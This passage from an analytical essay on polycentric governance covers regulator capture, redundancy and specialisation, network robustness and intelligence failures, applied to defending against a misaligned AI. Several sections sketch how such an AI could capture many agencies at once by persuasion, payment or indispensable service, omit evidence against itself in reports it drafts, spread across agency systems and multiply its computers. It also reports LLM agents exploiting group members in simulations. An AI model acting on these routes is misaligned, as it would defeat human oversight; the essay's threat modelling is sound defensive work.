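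Defenders of the American system reply that letting banks choose their regulator protects them from a tyrannical one and puts pressure on all regulators to drop needless rules. That may be true of some rules, but here exit works against the public, because a bank that leaves a strict regulator punishes it for doing its job. Exit protects the people a centre is meant to serve only if they are the ones who can leave, as when residents leave a corrupt town that serves somebody else. The depositors and taxpayers who would pay for Countrywide's mistakes had no say in who supervised it.

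### All of them, or any one?

Whether division helps depends largely on how many centres the captor needs to control. Suppose a captor has a 30 per cent chance of capturing any given centre, independently of the others. Replacing a single centre with three lowers the captor's chance of success from 30 per cent to 2.7 per cent (0.3³) if the captor needs all three, but raises it to 65.7 per cent (1 − 0.7³) if any one is enough.

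| Number of centres | Captor needs all | Captor needs a majority | Captor needs any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 21.6% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 16.3% | 83.2% |

As with NASA's launch approvals, the rule for combining the centres' decisions determines which column applies. If any one agency can stop a dangerous project, its backers have to capture all of them. If a firm can operate everywhere with a licence from any one regulator, it needs approval only from the most lenient, which was roughly Countrywide's position. To resist a captor who wants approval for something dangerous, a government should therefore require approval from every one of several centres.

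If a single agency can veto a decision, someone who wants to obstruct could capture that agency and halt useful work, including an investigation into the captor. Voting rules also don't help if the captor wants something that one agency can hand over by itself, such as a confidential file, and each additional agency with a copy gives the captor another place to get it.

The table also assumes that each small centre is as hard to capture as the large one it replaced. If small centres are easier to capture, three together are still harder to capture than one when the captor needs all three, as long as each falls less than about 67 per cent of the time. If the captor needs only two, that limit drops to about 36 per cent, so a little extra weakness in the small centres would cancel the benefit.

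### Two supervisors for the same bank

American banking provides unusually good evidence on what happens when two centres oversee the same firm. After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners began taking turns to inspect many state-chartered banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. The bank has no say in whose turn it is. This matters because a bank that plans to take risks may seek out a lenient regulator, so a comparison of banks under strict and lenient regulators would be weak evidence. Agarwal and colleagues used the rotation to compare how the two sets of examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. The final version of their paper appeared in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014, but the figures here come from the 2013 version.

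Each inspection ends with a rating from 1, which means little cause for concern, to 5, the worst. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 per cent. Where the federal examiner was the Federal Reserve, it made 73 per cent of the downgrades. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. During federal inspection periods, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Some began to adjust their accounts in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, which suggests that they expected those examiners to be stricter.

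Federal examiners could have been too harsh, but other results suggest that state examiners were too lenient. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. A bank was also more likely to fall into severe distress if its federal ratings had been worse than its state ones. An increase of one standard deviation in that gap went with a 40 per cent higher likelihood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove leniency caused the failures or the distress.

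The 2012 draft of the paper attributed some of the leniency to capture by the industry, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption as the cause. States with more convictions of corrupt officials did not have more lenient bank examiners, and in the lenient states fewer examiners later took jobs in finance. Examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was higher and in states that spent less on training or had fewer experienced examiners. State examiners seem to have been protecting local jobs, or missing problems, more often than selling favours. A troubled bank would have benefited either way, so a decision centre can serve the wrong interest without anybody bribing it.

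The start of the rotation is the most useful part of the study for judging overlapping centres. Before it, state and federal regulators both oversaw each bank continuously. When they began taking turns, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme, and the banks reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as weaker supervision, because they assume the stricter regulator had prevailed while both were present. Each bank had the same two regulators before and after, so a count of regulators would not have detected the change.

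Two regulators overseeing the same institution can also fail to act in time. The Office of Thrift Supervision and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation both oversaw Washington Mutual, a $300 billion savings bank that failed in September 2008. A congressional investigation attributed much of the failure to the two regulators' inconsistent oversight, which had delayed corrective action.

### Agencies that leave the work to others

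State and federal examiners had to inspect a bank when their turn came, but many agencies can decide how thoroughly to inspect. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models such agencies. In the model, a political leader chooses how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies may want a different outcome from the leader, and they choose their own policies or how much effort to put in.

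Ting found that extra agencies can help a leader whose aims the agencies do not share. They help less if even one agency has aims close to the leader's, since that agency would do much of what the leader wants anyway. They may also be unnecessary if the leader can take the task away from an agency that misuses it. This supports having a second agency as insurance against capture, especially where the first is hard to close down or replace.

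But several agencies can do worse than one, because each may leave the effort to the others, as some guards do. In a simple example, which is not Ting's, an agency values stopping a captor at 10, and an investigation costs it 6 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A lone agency will investigate, because the expected gain of 8 exceeds the cost. If a second agency is sure that the first will investigate, its own investigation would add only 16 percentage points to the chance of success. That is worth 1.6 to the second agency, so it stays out, and the public gets no more protection than one agency would provide.

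The public may get less protection if neither agency knows what the other will do. In the stable outcome, where neither could do better by changing how often it investigates, each investigates about 31 per cent of the time. Together they stop the captor 44 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the lone agency. With three agencies the figure falls to 35 per cent. A government could avoid this by making one agency clearly responsible for investigating and giving the second a separate duty to check the first. It would have to ensure that the second agency's staff gained from finding a fault.

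### How large can a group be before its leader stops worrying?

The threat that members will leave is supposed to stop a centre from exploiting them. In *The Delegation Dilemma* (October 2026), Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis worked out when that threat is strong enough. In their model, people form groups to share a fixed cost, and each group hands its decisions to one member, the centre. The centre can exploit the others for private gain, but if a member leaves as a result, fewer people share the cost and the centre pays more.

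In a large group, one departure hardly matters. The fear of losing a single member restrains the centre only if

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ))

where

- m is the number of people in the group, including the centre;
- κ is the group's fixed cost in each round, which members share equally;
- d is what the centre gains in each round by exploiting one member;
- L is the number of rounds that members must stay before they can leave;
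- δ is the probability that the arrangement continues after each round, so δᴸ is the probability that it lasts beyond those L rounds;
- α is the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves at the first opportunity.

The left-hand side comes from how the cost is shared. In a group of m people, a centre's share is κ/m. If one member leaves, that share rises by κ/(m(m − 1)) to κ/(m − 1). The centre compares this later loss, which happens only with probability α, with the immediate gain of d per round.

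Suppose κ = 12, d = 1 and δᴸ = 0.5. If exploited members always notice and leave (α = 1), the right-hand side is 12 and the largest safe group has four members. A centre in a group of four pays 3 per round and would pay 4 after losing a member, and this increase exactly cancels its gain of 1 from exploitation. In a group of five, its payment would rise only from 2.4 to 3, so exploitation would be profitable. If exploited members notice and leave only half the time (α = 0.5), the largest safe group has three members.

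Twelve people would then need at least three groups in the first case and four in the second for every group's centre to have reason to behave. This argument for many centres does not depend on the centres being honest or on local knowledge. But making the shared cost ten times as large only raises the limit on group size from four members to 11. Institutions that govern millions of people therefore cannot rely on the fear of losing one member, and need courts, audits or members who leave together.

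Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents controlled by the language model GPT-6 Luna. Five simulations began with all the agents in one group and five with every agent independent. With the costs the researchers chose, the formula allowed groups of three to seven. At least two groups of that size existed at some point in every simulation, and in 117 of the 200 periods overall. But the groups did not last. They grew to as many as 14 members, their centres exploited them, members left and new groups formed.

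Having several centres did little to protect the members. After the first period, centres exploited them 53 per cent of the time in the simulations that began with one group, and 42 per cent of the time in the others. When everyone started independent, centres took about 92 per cent of the gains from cooperation. When everyone started in one group, the members ended up worse off overall than if they had stayed alone.

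The agents behaved this way under rules that strongly favoured accountability. Exploited members always found out and had to leave at the next opportunity. Real members may never notice, or may stay because they have nowhere better to go. The formula assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves, but in the simulations a centre could recruit newcomers and win back old members. When shown the same situations, a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, started new exploitation in 42 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly mentioned that departing members could be replaced, while Luna's mostly mentioned higher future costs. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. Five random starting points and one simplified game are too little evidence to predict how human institutions, or other AI systems, would behave.

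The captor in this model is the group's own centre, but the formula gives some idea of how an outsider would change the result. Payments from outside increase what the centre gains from exploiting a member. In the example with a limit of four, adding 1 to that gain would lower the limit to three, and adding more than 5 would mean that the threat of leaving was not enough in even the smallest group. An outsider could also offer the centre a cheap service that halved the group's fixed cost. The limit would again fall to three, because the centre would have less need of members to share that cost.

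### A captor that can approach every centre at once

People who want to capture several decision centres have to spend time and money on each one, since each needs its own lobbyist or go-between. This gives a system with many centres some protection, even if each centre is weak. An AI system that can hold thousands of conversations at once would need much less extra effort than a human to approach ten agencies instead of one, whether it tried to persuade officials, pay them or make itself useful to them.

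*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

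In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The difference disappeared only when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. It normally made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation, but only about 12 under those limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

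The final experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

Officials deciding whether to ignore a warning are in a different position from survey participants deciding whether to donate money. Officials have colleagues, files and legal duties, and they may have more reason to distrust whoever is trying to persuade them. The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again, typically ten months later. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An AI might persuade an official to approve one request in a single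 afternoon, but capturing an agency for years by persuasion alone would probably take repeated contact. An AI that staff consult every day would have that contact.

The study does suggest that, as a precaution, agencies could limit how much text an outside AI system may send and give officials time to check it before they decide. But this would only reduce the AI's persuasiveness in each conversation to that of a coached elite debater. Hackenburg and colleagues list the auditors of a misaligned AI among the people it might try to persuade.

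Payment is easier for investigators to trace, and the AI would have to get the money first. But a captor in contact with every regulator could undo the separation that Laffont and Martimort's result depends on. It could tell each regulator what the others had found, or promise to pay only if all of them kept quiet, which would give each a reason to silence the rest.

Capture through useful service may be the hardest kind to guard against, because officials need not do anything wrong. If several agencies used the same AI system to sort complaints and draft reports, it could leave out evidence against itself, and staff who depended on it would have a reason not to look for faults. Rivals would have no bribe to expose. Moving to another agency would not help citizens if that agency used the same system.

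A method that works on one centre may also work on the others. Suppose again that each of three centres falls 30 per cent of the time, but that this now includes a one in ten chance that a single approach captures all three. A captor who needs all of them then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. That is lower than the 30 per cent for one centre, but about four times the 2.7 per cent for three centres that fall independently.

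Having many centres still has one advantage, because any of them might report an attempt to capture it. If each centre has a 20 per cent chance of reporting an attempt, attempts on ten centres have an 89 per cent chance of being reported at least once. This helps only if officials recognise the approach as improper and whoever receives the report acts on it. Officials may well recognise an offer of money as improper, but they may not see anything wrong with a persuasive memo or a helpful piece of software.

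## Do many centres help against an opponent that is new and chooses where to strike?

The calculations so far have used a known error rate for each agency, such as missing 20 per cent of threats. A government can learn such a rate only from the agency's record against many threats, and the rate stays accurate only while new threats resemble the old ones. For a new kind of threat, there is no record. Even if the rate is correct on average, an opponent that chooses its attacks can avoid those the agency usually catches and use those it usually misses.

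A threat can be new without choosing where to strike, or the reverse. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of mad cow disease, which nobody foresaw when farmers changed what they fed their animals. The disease did not spread by targeting the places with the weakest inspection. Burglars do look for the weakest lock, but the police have long experience with them. A misaligned AI could be both new and able to choose where to strike.

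### Resilience to known and unknown shocks

Researchers who study ecosystems and the communities that depend on them distinguish two kinds of resilience. Specified resilience protects one part of a system against one kind of shock, as a sea wall protects a town from floods. General resilience is the capacity to absorb shocks of all kinds, including those nobody has imagined.

*Community Resilience to Climate Change* cites a theory that systems which become very robust to frequent disturbances necessarily become fragile to rare ones. Its example is European travel, which came to depend heavily on aircraft while ships and trains received less attention. When ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded aircraft in 2010, the alternatives were inadequate.

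The Japanese earthquake of 2011 shows that specified resilience can fail even against a familiar danger. The sea walls were built for waves of up to 5.7 metres, but the tsunami reached 14. It also disabled the back-up diesel generators at nuclear power stations, because engineers had assumed the walls would hold when they chose where to put the generators. Carpenter and colleagues add that for floods, earthquakes and wildfires, the largest event on record is a very poor guide to the size of the next record.

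"General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events" lists nine conditions that support general resilience: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness, monitoring, leadership and trust. Polycentric governance appears under nestedness, because bodies at several levels can match their response to the size of the problem and back each other up. Modularity means dividing a system into compartments, as firebreaks divide a forest, so that damage in one does not spread.

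Some of these conditions conflict. A compartment that keeps out an epidemic may also keep out useful ideas, and Carpenter and colleagues describe the balance between modularity and openness as an unsolved research problem. Agencies that cut the computer links between them would be harder to infect all at once, but slower to warn each other. General resilience also costs money that a government could spend on threats it already knows about. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that only a few case studies show whether strategies for general resilience work over the long run, so their list is best read as a set of plausible hypotheses.

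### Different agencies or more of the same

Suppose that attacks come in three kinds, A, B and C, and that an agency can specialise in one of them. It misses 10 per cent of attacks of that kind and 90 per cent of all others. A government has three agencies, their errors are independent, and any one of them can trigger action. If each agency specialises in a different kind, all three miss an attack of any given kind with probability

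0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

or 8.1 per cent. If all three specialise in A, they miss only 0.1 per cent of A attacks (0.1³), but 72.9 per cent of B and C attacks (0.9³).

The harm from weaknesses that all the agencies share depends on whether an opponent chooses the attacks. Let mₖ be the share of attacks of kind k that every agency misses, and wₖ the share of all attacks that are of kind k. If attacks arrive in fixed proportions, as storms and accidents roughly do, the overall miss rate is the weighted average, Σ wₖmₖ. An opponent who knows the agencies' weaknesses will use only the kind of attack that all of them miss most often, so the miss rate rises to the largest mₖ.

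| What the three agencies specialise in | A attacks missed | B attacks missed | C attacks missed | Average if A, B and C are equally common | Opponent chooses among A, B and C | A fourth kind, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A and A | 0.1% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 48.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| A, A and B | 0.9% | 8.1% | 72.9% | 27.3% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| A, B and C | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 72.9% |

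Retraining one of the three A specialists to cover B nearly halves the average, but it does nothing against an opponent who chooses where to strike, because C is still uncovered. Retraining helps against that opponent only once all three kinds are covered.

A government that plans from past attacks may still choose the three A specialists in the first row. If 98 per cent of those attacks were of kind A and 1 per cent each of kinds B and C, three A specialists would have missed only 1.6 per cent of them, compared with 8.1 per cent for three different specialists. Three A specialists do better on past attacks whenever A makes up more than about 89 per cent of them. But an opponent who could see the government's choice would stop using A.

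Hiding the agencies' specialities would help somewhat. If all three had the same speciality and the opponent had to guess which, it would get past them 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 72.9 per cent if it knew. That is still six times the rate for three agencies with different, publicly known specialities.

*Unpacking the Various Meanings of Redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012), an analysis of military planning, distinguishes identical units that can replace one another from different units that can do the same job. American nuclear forces are an example of the second kind. Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles could each have inflicted massive damage on the Soviet Union, and an enemy who learned to defeat one would still have faced the others. But developing three different systems cost more than buying extra copies of one, and required more complicated training.

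In the example, the extra cost may well be justified. One A specialist catches 10 per cent of B attacks. Adding a second A specialist would raise this to 19 per cent, while adding a B specialist would raise it to 91 per cent. Against an opponent who uses B, adding the B specialist therefore provides nine times as much extra protection as adding another A specialist.

But the benefit depends on letting one agency trigger action by itself. If two of the three different specialists have to agree, they miss 82.8 per cent of attacks of every kind, because the agency that understands the attack can seldom persuade another to support it. Three A specialists miss fewer B attacks than that, 72.9 per cent, when any one of them can act. A majority rule suits agencies that are equally good judges of the same evidence, but it wastes most of what different specialists know. Letting any one of them act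 brings back the problem of false alarms, which is another reason to allow single agencies to take only minor, reversible steps.

### The attack that nobody covers

The last column of the table is the most worrying if the threat is new, because the three agencies miss 72.9 per cent of D attacks whatever they specialise in. Variety protects against the kinds of attack that somebody prepared for, but an opponent who discovers another kind can avoid that preparation.

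One response is to add a general-purpose agency that is mediocre at everything. Suppose it misses half of the attacks of each kind. Added to the three different specialists, it would reduce misses to about 4 per cent for A, B and C and 36 per cent for D. Adding a second A specialist instead would reduce misses of D only to 66 per cent. But the general-purpose agency would look far worse than an A specialist in any comparison based on A attacks, so a government that ranked agencies by past performance might close it. It is unclear whether such an agency could catch half of all attacks that nobody has imagined, but it might do so by watching for effects that many different attacks share, such as missing money or unexplained computer activity.

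Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), reach a similar conclusion with a more general model. They find that one strong skill is better than several weaker ones for solving a problem that any one of those skills could solve. But a defender is better off versatile than specialised, because an attacker needs only one line of attack to succeed. Differences between the members of a team also matter more in defence than in problem-solving.

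In one of their examples, an organisation faces 20 possible lines of attack. Each of two defenders has a 70 per cent chance of stopping an attack along any of ten lines and no chance along the rest. They stop a single attack along a random line 45.5 per cent of the time if they cover the same ten lines, and 70 per cent of the time if they split the 20 lines between them.

Geller and Misiurewicz average over all the lines, as if the attacker picked at random. Letting the attacker choose makes the difference between the two pairs of defenders much larger, because the first pair then stops nothing while the second still stops 70 per cent. It can also change which team is better, as another of their examples shows. One team has a 70 per cent chance of stopping an attack on each line. Another has a 97 per cent chance on four lines, a 90 per cent chance on 12 and none on the last four. The uneven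 team does slightly better against a single random attack, with an average chance of 73.4 per cent, but it never stops an attacker who knows about the four open lines.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Many people believe that a diverse group will outperform a group of the best individuals even when there is no opponent. Carpenter and colleagues make the milder claim that diversity matters as much as ability in solving complex problems, and cite a book by the social scientist Scott Page. Page's best-known argument for that claim is a theorem he published with the economist Lu Hong in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They found that a randomly selected team could do better than a team of the best performers.

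In the Hong-Page theorem, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and only one is the best. A problem-solver starts with some solution and either improves it or leaves it alone. When one member of a team gets stuck, another takes over from that point. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting solution.

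| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75 against about 0.69 for the others. But a team of copies of Solver 1 gets stuck at b if it starts from a or b. Solvers 2 and 3 together can get from a or b to c, and average 0.81, so the two weaker solvers outperform any number of copies of the strongest. Only a team containing Solvers 1 and 2 always reaches d. Solver 3 adds nothing to that team, because it never makes an improvement that Solver 1 could not.

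The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem a decade after it appeared, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She explains that its assumptions guarantee that no solver always finds the best solution alone and that all the solvers together always do. The assumptions also make extra copies of a solver useless. The theorem then compares a random group large enough to contain every type of solver with an equally large group of the best solvers.

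Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one copy of each solver, and that group solves every problem. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly produce more than 50 copies of the best solver, so the "best 50" are all the same, and they sometimes fail. She argues that this result doesn't apply to hiring, since no employer chooses among thousands of clones. She also found that the theorem, as Hong and Page stated it, is false unless no two solutions have the same value.

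Hong and Page also supported their claim with a simulation. Solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a ring, each following its own sequence of three step lengths. Ten solvers chosen at random outperformed the ten best of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result, but when she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness rather than diversity.

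*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) defends the theorem and rejects most of Thompson's criticisms as incorrect or irrelevant, but accepts that her point about randomness is valuable. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when. I think Thompson is right that the theorem adds little to its assumptions. But the assumptions are still useful because they show what a diverse group needs to succeed.

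The theorem assumes that for every solution short of the best, some member of the team can improve it. For agencies facing an attack, this would mean that every kind of attack has an agency that covers it, and a government cannot know whether that is true of a new threat. The theorem also assumes that everybody recognises an improvement. A team searching for the highest number can check each suggestion immediately, but an agency that hears another's warning often cannot tell whether it is right until the attack comes. Finally, the theorem assumes that the value of each solution stays the same while the team searches, whereas an opponent may change its plan as soon as the agencies make progress.

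Members of a varied team may also misunderstand each other. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, added communication errors to Hong and Page's model and in some versions made errors more likely between less similar members. Diverse teams still tended to do better, but the size of their advantage depended on how hard the problem was and how the team worked together. A way of working that reduced the harm from misunderstanding in one setting could increase it in another. A government that appoints very different agencies therefore also has to work out how they will explain their findings to each other.

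### Networks with a few busy hubs

Agencies pass warnings along a network, and the arrangement of its links affects what an opponent can achieve by disabling a few agencies. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes joined by 20,000 links. In one, every node had roughly the same number of links. In the other, called scale-free, most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had a great many.

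They measured how far apart the nodes were by counting the links on the shortest path between each pair and taking the average. Then they removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected.

Random failures hardly affected the scale-free network. Even after 5 per cent of its nodes had failed, the average distance between the rest was unchanged, because a random failure nearly always hits a node with few links. When Albert and colleagues instead removed the most connected 5 per cent, the distance doubled, and at about 18 per cent the network broke into many small pieces. In the more even network, it made little difference whether they removed nodes at random or started with the most connected, and the network held together until about 28 per cent of its nodes had been removed.

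They found the same weakness in a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between nodes, but removing the most connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled it. The network began to break apart when the share removed in this targeted way reached about 3 per cent. The map is more than 25 years old, so these figures don't describe today's internet.

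A long record of surviving accidents is therefore poor evidence that a system will survive an attack. A hundred agencies that exchange warnings through one national centre might lose several members every year with little effect, and then lose nearly all contact with each other when somebody disables the centre. Checking how many agencies could still reach each other without the three busiest organisations might reveal this weakness, which a simple count of agencies would not.

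Removing the hubs has a drawback, because before any damage, messages had fewer steps to travel in the scale-free network than in the even one. The model also leaves out repair and deception, which both matter for agencies. Its nodes do not repair themselves or find new partners, as people do when a telephone line fails, and they do not pass on false messages. An opponent that took over a real hub without disabling it could alter or hold back warnings, and the network would look intact.

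### Three intelligence failures

Intelligence services are a closer test than transit agencies or fisheries, because they face opponents who hide and plan. But the evidence is still biased, because successful services often keep quiet about the attacks they prevent, while failures lead to public inquiries that benefit from hindsight.

#### The United States before 11 September 2001

Several parts of the American government had signs of al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001 before they happened. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, the CIA learned early in 2000 that one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa, and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man's name went on a watchlist until late August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned his headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American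 flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking, but headquarters thought the evidence was too weak to seek a warrant to search his computer.

The agencies had detected pieces of the plot, so the main failure was in communication. Nobody had the Phoenix warning, news of the Minneapolis arrest and the CIA's information about the two men together to compare. FBI headquarters also failed to act, although it had both the warning and news of the arrest. The pieces look more obvious now than they did among thousands of other reports, and combining them might not have stopped the attacks.

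This is weak evidence against having many agencies, but strong evidence against assuming that they will combine their findings. Congress responded in 2004 by creating a director of national intelligence and giving a national counterterrorism centre the job of combining information. Such a centre shortens the path that information takes between agencies, but it also becomes a hub. The system remained complicated after these changes, and Doran describes a "bewildering amount of fragmentation, overlap, and duplication" in the counterterrorism work of the following decade.

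#### The estimate on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. This was a false alarm, the opposite of the 2001 error.

Some agencies had caught part of the error. The State Department's intelligence bureau was not convinced that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Energy Department experts, who knew most about enriching uranium, doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for this, but their department accepted on other grounds that the nuclear programme was probably restarting. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons.

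On these points, variety worked as its advocates hope. The estimate also printed the dissenters' doubts. But its main judgements followed the majority rather than the specialists who knew most about the tubes. This is the weakness of majority voting among different specialists, although here the minority was trying to stop an alarm, not raise one.

No agency dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so a rule that every agency must agree would have removed the nuclear judgement but left these in place. The agencies had separate staffs, but they failed to detect the error because they shared sources and assumptions. Much of the biological case relied on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had questioned him and passed on his reports. It is uncertain how much a better estimate would have changed, since political leaders had other reasons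 for going to war.

#### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel when they attacked on 6 October 1973, although Israeli intelligence had seen their armies gathering. Military intelligence, which dominated the national assessment, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. It therefore interpreted the preparations as an exercise. This was easier to believe because Israel had raised its readiness that spring, at considerable expense, for an attack that military intelligence had doubted and that never came.

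The agency had detected the signs but misjudged what they meant, and the government mobilised its reserves too late. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, wanted more than one body to assess such evidence. Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, gained its own research division, the Foreign Ministry strengthened its research, and military intelligence set up a small office to argue against prevailing views. Few governments have so deliberately followed Landau's advice to create rival analysts.

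On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. In November, The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. In July 2023, a signals intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a more senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The night before the attack, Israeli officials noticed unusual signs in Gaza, including Hamas members switching on Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed these signs and decided to wait.

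Israeli intelligence collected the warnings, and at least some reached people who could have acted on them. The failure was in how officials judged the warnings and responded. Many senior officials believed that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm, and Hamas had encouraged this belief by staying out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza. Rival units give little protection if an opponent can persuade most of their leaders of the same false belief. The reform of the 1970s may still have prevented other surprises, and one failure in 50 years does not show that it was useless.

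Hamas also chose its targets carefully. Drones struck observation and communication towers along the border, and gunmen overran the headquarters of the division responsible for Gaza. These attacks left many units without orders or a clear picture of what was happening. Israel had many soldiers and several intelligence bodies, but its defence of the border depended on a few hubs.

A rule that let a single warning trigger a limited response might have helped more than another assessment unit. Stationing extra troops and aircraft near Gaza for one night would have taken far fewer resources than mobilising the reserves, and commanders could have reversed it in the morning. Under such a rule, the analyst who recognised the plan would not have had to convince officers who thought it impossible.

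## Can separate centres detect and respond in time?

On the night before Hamas attacked, Israeli officers had a few hours to decide what the signs from Gaza meant. Most benefits of polycentric governance come from much slower processes, because centres must see what others have done before they can adjust.

### Learning takes rounds

Mutual adjustment and trial and error both happen in rounds, and a threat that does its harm within days may leave no time for even one. In mutual adjustment, one city changes its rules, its neighbours see the effect and change theirs, and the first city responds. In trial and error, a fishing village sets a new catch limit, waits a season to see whether the stock recovers, and then keeps the limit or drops it. Even villages that try different limits in the same season need another season to copy the best one. A fishery with one season a year gets about one round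 a year, and the Los Angeles water basins needed decades to pass lessons from one lawsuit to the next.

The centres also have to survive their mistakes. If each round carries a 10 per cent chance of a mistake from which the system cannot recover, the chance of getting through ten rounds is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). Mistakes also have to stay local, as when a bad fishing rule depletes the fish in only one bay. If an AI uses its access to one agency to enter the others, they have no time to learn from the first agency's failure.

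Defenders of polycentric governance could reply that centres can do much of their adjusting in advance, by rehearsing together and agreeing who will do what. Computers that share warnings automatically could also shorten a round from months to minutes. Both would help, but people can only rehearse for attacks that somebody has imagined.

### A race between agreement and growth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned AI starts with one computer and the number it controls doubles every day. A single centre has the same chance of noticing it each day and takes ten days on average. If five such centres watch independently, the first notices it after two days on average.

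If one centre takes T days to detect the threat, the first of n independent centres takes T/n. If it then takes c days to act, and the threat doubles every d days, the threat grows by a factor of 2 to the power (T/n + c)/d. The table gives this factor for the average detection times.

| Arrangement | Days until detection | Days from detection to action | Growth of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre | 10 | 0.5 | about 1,450 times |
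| Five centres that agree in 4 days | 2 | 4 | 64 times |
| Five centres that agree in 20 days | 2 | 20 | about 4 million times |
| Five centres, and the first to detect the threat acts alone | 2 | 0 | 4 times |

Five centres do better than one as long as they agree within eight and a half days. If they take longer, they lose more time agreeing than they saved by noticing early.

Adding more centres soon stops helping. Going from one centre to five brings detection forward by eight days, but going from five to ten gains only one more day. Larger groups also tend to take longer to agree. If every centre has to brief every other one, one briefing at a time, and each briefing takes a fifth of a day, five centres need 4 days and ten need 18. Three centres would then do best, acting after about four and a half days, when the threat has grown to 23 times its original size. With ten centres, it would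 have grown to about 500,000 times its original size. Real agencies can hold several briefings at once, so the best number would usually be higher than three.

These delays hardly matter if the threat grows slowly. If it doubled every year, it would grow by about 4 per cent in the 20 days the five centres take to agree, and by about 2 per cent in the time the single centre takes. Studies of fisheries and aquifers were therefore unlikely to show how much harm slow agreement can do.

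Having several centres is most valuable as protection against a very late discovery, an advantage that the averages understate. One time in 20, a single centre would take 30 days or more to notice the threat, which would by then have grown about a billionfold. With five centres, the equivalent delay is six days, in which the threat would grow 64-fold.

That advantage disappears if all five centres overlook the same signs. They might then need ten days to notice the threat and four more to agree, by which time it would have grown about 16,000-fold, a worse result than with one centre. No real threat would double every day for long, because it would run out of computers to take over.

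The arrangement in the last row of the table looks best, but it requires the first centre to have the power to stop the threat everywhere, and it brings the usual increase in false alarms.

### Who may stop the aircraft?

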